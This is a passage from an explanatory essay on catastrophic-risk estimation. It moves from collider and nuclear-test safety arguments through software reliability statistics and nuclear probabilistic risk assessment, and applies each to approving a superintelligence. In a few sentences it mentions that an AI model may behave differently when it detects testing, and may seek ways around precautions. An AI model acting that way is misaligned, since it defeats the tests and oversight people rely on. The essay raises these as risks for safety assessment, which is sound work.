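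However, no known calculation could have produced the number. Kent notes that the 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. In the 1970s Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was impossible rather than improbable. In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Bethe's accounts differ on whether Buck or Compton made the mistake, but in all of them the number did not come from the physics.

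Later writers have also changed the figure. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times lower, and a historian quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* gives three in ten million. The physicist Max Tegmark has since named a proposed measure of AI risk the "Compton constant". Buck's article is fair evidence of how much risk Compton was prepared to accept, but not of how large the risk was.

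### Cosmic rays and the RHIC collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Public concern in 1999 led to an official safety review. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possible catastrophes:

- A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The reviewers calculated that gravity in the collisions would be weaker than the nuclear force by a factor of at least 10^22.
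- Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a collision might tip it into another. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- A collision might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. If it had a negative charge, it could attract ordinary nuclei and absorb them until it had consumed the planet.

A strangelet catastrophe could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, very small pieces of it survived long enough to matter, the stable form had a negative charge, and the collider could make it. Jaffe and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to doubt each condition and said those reasons alone were enough to rule out the danger.

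Physicists also used the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and they include heavy nuclei with more energy than any collider can supply. If collisions at these energies could cause a catastrophe, they should have done so already. Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated in 1983 that about 10^47 comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe from which an effect could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 over ten years. Dividing RHIC's total by the cosmic-ray total gives an upper bound of about 2 in 10^36 on the chance that RHIC would change the state of empty space.

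For strangelets the comparison is less direct. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without converting it to strange matter, but Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that these collisions differ from those in a collider. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would keep moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up when it hit other nuclei. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and survive. The Moon's survival would then be weak evidence that RHIC is safe.

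Dar and colleagues looked instead at cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. They estimated how often heavy cosmic-ray nuclei have collisions equivalent to RHIC's, and assumed that the resulting strangelets had gathered in interstellar gas for ten billion years. New stars form from that gas. If *p* is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet, a star like the Sun would contain about 10^16 × *p* strangelets. Each contaminated star would eventually blow up in something like a supernova, so a galaxy of 25 billion stars would have about 2.5 × 10^16 × *p* of these explosions a year.

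Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, and Dar and colleagues reasoned that someone would have noticed if strangelets were increasing that number by more than half. That allows at most 0.0025 extra explosions per galaxy a year, so *p* must be below 10^-19. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, which gives an upper limit of 2 in a billion per year on the chance of catastrophe.

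Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in this argument. Even if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, instead of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, or 1.5 million times the bound of 2 in a billion. The overall risk could then be as low as the bound only if the chance of catastrophe, if the argument contained an error, was below about 7 in 10 million, and the 30 steps cannot establish that.

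Other physicists soon found ways the bound could fail. Jaffe and colleagues describe one in which strangelets decay after more than a ten-millionth of a second. Strangelets made in space would decay long before a star could absorb them, while one made at RHIC might last long enough to do harm. Kent (2000) identified several more in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Jaffe and colleagues replied that none of these loopholes made a dangerous strangelet more likely, since the theoretical reasons against it were unaffected. That is a good answer to someone who treats every flaw in the bound as a sign of danger, but it also means that the case for RHIC depended mainly on confidence in theory, which nobody had quantified.

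### Kent's criticisms

Kent objected more to the physicists' conclusions than to their physics. The cosmic-ray argument gives an upper bound on the risk, and the true risk might be zero. Anyone who relies on the bound alone must therefore ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were that high.

Over RHIC's planned ten years, the bound of 2 in a billion per year comes to 2 in 100 million. Multiplying that by a world population of 6 billion gives 120 expected deaths. Kent thought nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists who derived the bound, called this multiplication "absurd".

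Kent also compared the bound with British rules on nuclear waste, which capped the yearly risk of killing about five people at one in a million. Scaled up to the world's population, that limit becomes about 10^-15 per year, two million times stricter than the RHIC bound. Counting future generations would make it stricter still. Kent conceded that a cost-benefit analysis might justify a looser limit, because basic research sometimes saves lives. But Brookhaven had told the public that the risk was negligible, not that the benefits outweighed it.

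Several of the physicists' statements were wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the annual risk were equal to their bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. In the first version of the official review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, they removed such remarks and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. By then the US government had approved the experiments, based partly, as Kent understood it, on the original version. The physicists made these mistakes when interpreting their results, so rechecking the physics would not have revealed them.

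### What survivors can observe

In 2005, Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a different flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. The argument treats the Earth's long survival as evidence that catastrophes are rare, but people can only observe a past in which their planet survived.

A safe past is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems if the catastrophe would have left nobody to record it. Suppose that in one universe collisions are harmless and all of a thousand inhabited planets survive, while in another they are so dangerous that only one of a thousand does. The people on that last planet would look back on billions of years without a catastrophe, just as people in the safe universe would, so they could not tell from their history which universe they live in.

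This problem, often called survivor bias, affects some of the evidence more than the rest. Astronomers can watch a distant star explode without being harmed, so counts of supernovae are largely free of it. The bias is worst for a change in the state of empty space, because the change would travel as fast as light and nobody could see it before it arrived.

Tegmark and Bostrom solved this problem by using the date their planet formed, which survivors could have found to be different. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before a catastrophe had reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, which would be surprising in a very dangerous universe. They combined this with the review's data on cosmic rays and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

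The corrected bound was lower than the one Dar and colleagues had published, so the flaw had not hidden a danger. But Ord and colleagues point out that RHIC had by then run for five years on a safety report with a gap that its authors and critics had missed. The correction also depends on a model of how fast planets form and on a disputed way of reasoning from the fact that we exist, and either could be wrong.

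### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, reaches higher energies than RHIC, and public fears about it centred on black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how the case for its safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that under some theories the LHC could. CERN replied in a 2003 report that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which theorists predict but nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether it happens, and CERN commissioned further work.

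Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published the result in 2008. As Ord and colleagues describe it, the paper makes three arguments in succession, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay rapidly.
2. If they do not decay, those made by cosmic rays should usually carry an electric charge, and matter such as the Earth would stop them. The Earth's survival would then be evidence that they are harmless. A collider could be more dangerous than cosmic rays only if black holes shed their charge quickly, and a black hole that can do that but cannot evaporate probably contradicts known physics.
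3. If they neither decay nor keep their charge, they still have to absorb matter. On some assumptions this would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime. On the others, cosmic rays would also have made black holes that rapidly destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remnants of dead stars, and astronomers can see that these have lasted far too long for that.

This safety case fails only if all three arguments fail, whereas a chain of 30 steps fails if any one step does. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The assumption of independence is the weak point in this calculation. If the failure of one argument gave each later one a 50% chance of failing too, the chance would be 0.25%, or 2,500 times higher. The arguments about decay and charge both depend on how quantum theory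 applies to black holes, so one mistake might defeat both. The evidence from white dwarfs is more independent because it starts from observations of stars.

The people who made the safety arguments were connected through CERN. Johnson notes that all five members of CERN's safety group, including Mangano, worked in its theory division, and that Giddings was expecting a visiting post at CERN. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". In context, he meant that every new speculation came back to the cosmic-ray argument, which he thought had already settled the matter. Johnson thinks the changing rationale for safety could be a sign that the research aimed at a particular result. But the rationale could also have changed because critics kept testing a true conclusion, so the official would want reviewers with nothing to gain from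 the answer.

Expert reviews at the LHC missed simpler errors. In 2007 one of the collider's magnets blew apart in a test because its designers had overlooked a basic balance of forces. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed the mistake.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster and wrote that there was no significant risk. Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable number of deaths to find how sure one would have to be of this. With 6.5 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is at least 6.5 × 10^9 × P(X), and P(X) is at least P(X|¬A) × P(¬A). So if *l* is the largest acceptable number of expected deaths:

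P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ *l* / (6.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^-10 × *l*

To keep expected deaths below 1,000, the chance that the safety argument contains a serious error, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does, must be below 1.5 in 10 million. Ord and colleagues generously assume that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as this one contains a serious error. The chance of catastrophe given such an error must then be below 0.15%. If one in 1,000 such arguments contains a serious error, that chance must be below 0.015%. If society would tolerate only ten expected deaths, all of these limits would be a hundred times lower.

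Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to assume such a low figure without a further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word. Their inequality doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous. A physicist could reasonably answer that even if Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake, cosmic rays would still have been colliding at higher energies for billions of years, which keeps P(X|¬A) very low. But that answer can't depend on the flawed argument, and somebody has to state it and check it.

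### What safe operation adds

Nuclear tests did not ignite the atmosphere, and neither collider destroyed the Earth. The colliders' record provides as little evidence about the published risk bounds as forty accident-free years provide about an industrial plant's risk. Even if the true risk had been one in 1,000 per year, which is 500,000 times the bound for RHIC, the chance of twenty safe years would have been 98%. Survivor bias weakens the evidence further, because no one would have been left to observe a catastrophe.

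A good outcome does not show that the safety argument was sound. RHIC was harmless even though the original cosmic-ray argument was flawed. The Earth's survival also does not refute Ord and colleagues' figure of 0.3%, which was never a forecast of disaster.

The evidence on nuclear weapons is better because it includes more than the fact that people survived past tests. It also includes the Oak Ridge measurements and bomb designers' experience of how hard it is to ignite even liquid deuterium, which fuses far more easily than nitrogen. In 1979 two physicists calculated that the oceans could sustain a reaction only if they held twenty times as much deuterium as they do, and that starting it would still take a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, yielded 50 megatons. These results explain why the atmosphere did not ignite, so they also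 apply to tests that nobody has carried out.

### What the physicists had

The physicists could make these judgments because experiments had already tested their theories in similar conditions, and because they had a short list of ways the device could cause a catastrophe and could examine each one. For the colliders, they also had a natural experiment at higher energies than any machine could reach.

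For superintelligence, researchers have no tested theory that predicts, from a system's design and training, how it will behave once it is far more capable than the people checking it. They can experiment on today's AI systems, but they then have to reason from weaker systems to a stronger one. Physicists assessing colliders could reason from a more extreme case to a milder one, because cosmic rays already cause more violent collisions than colliders do.

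Astronomers have seen no sign of a runaway superintelligence elsewhere in the universe, but nobody knows whether anyone has ever built one. We therefore have no count of harmless trials to compare with Hut and Rees's 10^47 collisions.

A short list would be the hardest of the three to obtain. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could go through the nuclei in the air to find the pairs that would release the most energy, and nitrogen would behave the same way whatever precautions anyone took. But a superintelligence might look for ways around the precautions, including some that the people who drew up the list could not have imagined.

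## What testing without a failure can show

The company has no tested theory of how a superintelligence would behave, so it might offer test results instead. Suppose it reports that its AI systems have completed three million trials without a dangerous failure. Doctors and engineers often interpret results like this, and the arithmetic is the same for any kind of trial.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability of failure, *p*, on every trial, and the result of one trial does not affect another. Its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. A system with a high failure rate would be unlikely to manage a long run, so statisticians look for the failure rate at which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

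(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the upper limit on the rate of that side effect is 1 in 1,000. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now require drug companies to use it when a side effect of interest does not occur in their trials.

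The limit has 95% confidence, which means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit. Greater confidence takes more trials. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a safety system that responds correctly 4,602 times in a row. That supports 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 times. For 95% confidence, about 3,000 correct responses in a row would be enough.

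By the rule of three, the company's trials support an upper limit of one in a million per trial, the same figure as its estimate of the risk. But the total risk also depends on how often the system is used. If it carried out ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean ten failures a day. When researchers report that a treatment did no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for harm, and how many patients they studied for how long. A drug that damages the liver only after five years could pass any number of one-year trials.

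### The chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a program that has not yet failed is likely to keep running. They assume that failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate, λ per hour, so the chance of running for another *t* hours is e^(−λt). To represent an observer who knows nothing about the program, they start with a prior that treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After *x* hours without a failure, Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution with density x·e^(−λx), which favours low failure rates. Averaging the chance of survival over this distribution gives:

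P(no failure for t more hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × x·e^(−λx) dλ = x/(x + t)

Without other evidence, a program that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of another million. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

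Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. So they also work out what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, she would have to start at 45.8%, so nearly all of her final confidence comes from what she believed before the test.

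The company might try to justify a strong prior by pointing to its record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has met its target in all of its *n* uses. For someone who began with no opinion about the method, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe AI systems in a row, the next would have an 11 in 12 chance of being safe, which leaves a risk of about 8%. Even this figure assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no convincing way to measure how similar projects are. A superintelligence would differ from all its predecessors in how much it could do, and that difference is the main reason to worry about it.

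### One failure in a billion flights

Airliners must meet requirements far stricter than any test of this kind can confirm. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. This limit is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test for a similar requirement. Their example is a flight-control program with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or an average of one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. To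 show with 95% confidence that the program meets the requirement, they would need three billion failure-free flights, or 30 billion hours, by the rule of three.

Testing faster than real time helps only with some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month in use and testers can try ten a second, they could test for the same requirement in about 16 days. But a flight-control program receives at least ten inputs a second, so testers have no long gaps to skip. Checking whether each output is correct can also take longer than producing it.

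### Fixing faults as they appear

Engineers normally fix each fault they find and carry on testing. Reliability-growth models use the pattern of failures to predict how reliable the program has become, which might seem to make such a long test unnecessary. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on data from an earlier experiment with six programs.

One of them, program A1, failed on 98% of inputs after the testers removed its first bug, on 11% after the second and on 0.08% after the sixth. On average, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. By then the remaining bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 10^14 inputs, or 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.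 These figures assume that a trend fitted to six bugs continues until the program is hundreds of billions of times more reliable.

Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures usually show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program. Engineers therefore still need to see the program run for a long time without failing before they can be confident in the latest repair.

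### Separately written versions

Another approach is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose there are three versions, each with a one in a million chance of failing on a given input. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 × (one in a million)^2, or three in a trillion. With one input a second, Butler and Finelli calculate, the whole system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Testers could confirm each version's failure rate separately, so they would not have to test the whole system for such rare failures.

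The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the same three versions could have any chance from zero to about 1% of failing together in an hour. They describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of a program and ran a million test cases. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions can share faults even when the teams writing them never communicate, because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

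Testing cannot show that versions of a program fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still reveal no joint failures. The engineers might then conclude that the versions were independent, when joint failures were actually a thousand times more frequent than they thought. A company that used several AI systems to check a superintelligence's actions would have the same problem, especially if it had trained them on similar data.

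### Starting from partial confidence

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini responded to researchers who had often cited their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit on how low a failure rate anyone could show for software, such as one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They wrote that they had never proposed a fixed limit, and that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor is in a claimed failure rate.

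Bishop and colleagues found a practical example of the problem at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency was supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and regulators eventually accepted a figure of one in 1,000, partly because the station had a simpler backup system. At one stage, the argument seemed to be that because people were reasonably confident in one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as certain.

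To find out when such an argument works, Bishop and colleagues used a method later called conservative Bayesian inference. A standard Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, which gives a probability for every range of possible failure rates. Experts can rarely justify that much detail. In the conservative version, an expert states only one or two beliefs she can defend, such as 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. The analyst then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst result.

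Before any testing, the worst case is easy to find. Suppose the expert has doubt *x* that the failure rate is at most *y*, so her confidence is 1 − x. If the claim is true, the highest failure rate it allows is *y*. If the claim is false, the worst possibility is a system that is certain to fail. The overall probability of failure is therefore at most:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With 99% confidence in a failure rate of one in 100,000, the doubt *x* is 0.01 and the claimed rate *y* is 0.00001, so the bound is just over 1%. Nearly all of that comes from the doubt. To treat a failure rate of one in 1,000 as a safe figure at Sizewell B, an expert would have needed 99.91% confidence in a rate of one in 10,000.

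This is Ord and colleagues' formula, with the doubt *x* as P(¬A) and the claimed rate *y* as P(X|A). It assumes the worst outcome if the argument is flawed, so P(X|¬A) is 1. The official would no longer have to estimate P(X|¬A), but the company would have to meet a much harder standard. She would need to be 99.9991% confident in its estimate of one in a million for it to satisfy a limit of one in 100,000. The company could fairly object that a flawed safety argument does not make catastrophe certain, but it would then have to give evidence for a lower P(X|¬A).

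### How testing reduces the doubt

Bishop and colleagues describe the result from prior beliefs alone as too conservative for practical use. Testing quickly improves it, because a system certain to fail would fail its first test. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails rarely enough to have passed the tests but often enough to be dangerous. After *n* successes, the failure rate of such a system is about 1/*n*.

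The table gives their results for an expert who starts out 99% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 2,000, or 0.05%. In the last two columns, part of that 99% is her confidence that the system is perfect, meaning it has no faults and can never fail.

| Failure-free trials | No belief in perfection | 50% belief in perfection | 90% belief in perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% | 1.02% | 1.00% |
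| 1 | 0.30% | 0.28% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.085% | 0.060% | 0.040% |
| 100 | 0.054% | 0.028% | 0.008% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% | 0.019% | 0.003% |

Unless the expert gives some probability to the system being perfect, the worst-case figure never falls below 0.05%, however many tests the system passes. She has said only that the failure rate is probably no higher than 0.05%, so in the worst case it is exactly 0.05%. If she does allow for perfection, a long run of successes makes perfection more likely, and the figure can keep falling.

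Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to defend the belief that a program is perfect than the belief that it has a tiny failure rate. An expert might reason that the designers may have got a program completely right because its task and design are simple and mathematicians have verified parts of it. It is harder to justify saying that a program is too complex to be free of faults but will almost never fail. Modern AI is closer to the second description. A superintelligence could make ordinary mistakes and still have no chance of causing a catastrophe, so the company would not have to show that the system was perfect. But the company would need some evidence that no situation could lead the system to cause a catastrophe, and it could not appeal to the simplicity of the design.

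Under this method, a strong prior can make a modest number of tests very informative. If the official began with 99% confidence in the company's estimate of one in a million, a little over 400 failure-free trials would bring the worst-case risk below one in 100,000. The trials would have to be independent, representative, and each as likely to cause a catastrophe as the deployment she is judging.

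### When tests are correlated

Assuming that test results are independent is a stronger assumption than it looks. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate what happens when an assessor thinks the results may be positively correlated, so that passing one test makes passing the next more likely. They could be correlated if all the tests were too easy, or if the people checking the results kept missing the same kind of failure.

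In the extreme case, test results are perfectly correlated, so the system passes either every test or none. If its failure rate is one in 10,000, it has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, whether there are ten tests or ten million. Tests after the first therefore provide no further evidence of reliability.

Salako and Zhao work out the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero. Even a reliable system would probably fail eventually if the tests were independent, so an extremely long run without a failure starts to suggest that the tests cannot reveal failures. Confidence eventually falls in this way if the assessor starts with any suspicion, however small, that the test results are positively correlated.

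A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusions an assessor can draw from them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which a system that cannot be perfect passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 21,000. If she instead thinks there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the worst-case limit at the same confidence rises to one in 10. An assessor with good evidence that the tests were sound could rule out such worst cases. She would have to get that evidence by examining the tests, because running more of them would not help.

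A belief in perfection prevents this fall in confidence, because a perfect system would also pass every test. Confidence still levels off below certainty. Salako and Zhao's formula puts the limit at about 93% for a 70% prior belief in perfection and a 5% belief in positive correlation. They doubt that a belief in perfection is reasonable for self-driving cars, because the software uses machine learning for a complex task and nobody can expect it to be free of faults.

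### When a test finds a failure

A few failures can increase confidence in the long run. Salako and Zhao explain that if a system fails occasionally and then passes very many tests, the results cannot be perfectly correlated. The failures also show that the tests can detect at least some faults. Worst-case confidence can then approach certainty, though each failure greatly increases the number of successes required.

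Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many independent tests it takes to reach a 99% chance that a system will work correctly the next 46 times, and how many more it takes if one test fails. With a standard prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, it takes 4,602 tests with no failures and 9,229 with one. When they keep only a few broad features of that prior and assume the worst about the rest, it takes between 39,000 and 47,000 tests with no failures, and between 52,000 and 63,000 with one.

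If the assessor's beliefs are too vague, a single failure can make the target impossible to reach. The failure rules out the possibility that the system is perfect. If the assessor has no separate belief about very low failure rates, the worst case is then a rate too high for the target, and no number of later successes can reduce it.

When a test reveals a fault, developers may fix it, discard the earlier results and start a new run. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and David Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair did not change the system's reliability. If an AI company found dangerous behaviour, trained the model to stop it and reported only the failure-free run that followed, it would be leaving out some of the most important evidence.

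### Trials of AI systems

AI developers can run millions of trials quickly and cheaply, so they can avoid some of the delay that Butler and Finelli described. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had already made very long tests feasible for ordinary software. They warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the method for deciding which outputs are failures.

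Until the company has permission to build a superintelligence, it can test only weaker systems. Its three million trials support an upper limit on how often those systems fail under test conditions. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that engineers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because they had no way to measure how demanding an environment was. They were discussing a single program, but the company would be changing both the program and the environment.

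Trials of the finished system would be more relevant, but their conditions would still differ from those of deployment. The company would have good reason not to give an untested superintelligence control of a real power grid or biology laboratory. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If a system behaves well because of something all the tests share, its results are correlated in the way that worried Salako and Zhao, and further successes add very little evidence to the first. Testers may also struggle to recognise a dangerous action if the system is much more capable than they are.

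Tests are much better at showing that an estimate is too low than at confirming it. If the true failure rate were one in a million per trial, the chance of a failure in the first 1,000 trials would be about one in 1,000, so a dangerous failure that early would be strong evidence against the company's estimate. A thousand successes would provide almost no evidence for it, as with the industrial plant's forty accident-free years.

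The company might propose deploying the superintelligence gradually and collecting evidence as it goes. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a year without a catastrophe would give someone with no other evidence only an even chance of another year without one. The official may have other evidence, but the rule also assumes that conditions stay the same. If the company gave the system more responsibility after each successful year, the earlier years would become less and less representative of the next. Running the just over 400 trials required by the other calculation would also be impractical, because each trial would have to be a full deployment of a superintelligence for the whole period covered by the official's limit.

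Airliners fly with software that nobody has shown to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. The aviation industry acknowledged in its own guidance, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, that the available methods could not estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. Regulators relied on good engineering practice instead. Some complex products, such as American telephone exchanges, turned out to be extremely reliable, but engineers knew this only after many copies had been in use for a long time.

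Engineers can build such a record because people are left to learn from each failure. After an air crash, investigators can look for the cause and regulators can ground similar aircraft. The first real failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it.

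## Building an estimate from component steps

The company cannot test a superintelligence it has not built, but it could study the steps that would have to happen before one caused a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they break a rare accident into more ordinary events, estimate each one's probability and combine the results. This lets them estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened, using records of how often pumps, valves and operators fail.

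### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts start by listing the initiating events that could set off an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. Each path through the tree ends in a safe shutdown or in some degree of damage. Analysts estimate the branch probabilities using fault trees, which trace a safety system's failure back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

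The arithmetic is simple if the events are independent:

P(all of them happen) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(at least one happens) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Analysts multiply the probabilities of the steps along each path, then add the results for the paths that end in damage. They can add them because, when probabilities are small, the chance of at least one event is close to the sum of the individual probabilities.

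Suppose a reactor has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a burst pipe, and either of two pumps can then cool the core. If each pump fails one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000, and the chance of a damaged core is one in 10 million per year. But suppose both pumps use the same power supply, which fails one time in 1,000. The chance that neither pump works rises from one in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, so the accident is about 11 times as likely. This is a common-cause failure, in which one flaw disables safeguards that are supposed to back each other up. An analyst who overlooked the shared power supply could not discover the mistake by checking the arithmetic.

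### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to Nuclear News (2021), he planned to use fault trees, more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data to add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the project. According to an NRC history, some officials wanted to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

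Critics attacked the calculations, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). That year the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It found that the study had greatly understated the error bounds on its accident probabilities, and the NRC accepted this finding. The committee also found that the executive summary did not sufficiently emphasise the uncertainty and had lent itself to misuse.

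Lewis explained the main criticism on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had estimated the risk too high or too low, but he was sure they had greatly understated their uncertainty. He agreed with the interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were. The nuclear industry was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended an earlier review by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the study's results were too low by a factor of four at most, and probably too high.

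In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators made things worse by reducing the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, so the accident helped restore the method's reputation.

Cores have since melted at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years, so the rate for the three accidents is about one per 7,000 reactor-years, or three times the rate in WASH-1400. But three accidents are too few to establish a rate, and are statistically compatible with anything from about one in 2,300 to one in 32,000, a range that includes the study's figure. The comparison is also rough because Rasmussen's team analysed two American reactors, and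 Chernobyl's design was very different. After half a century of operation, it is still hard to say whether the estimate was right to within a factor of three.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle provides a clearer test because it failed more often. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle *Challenger*, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

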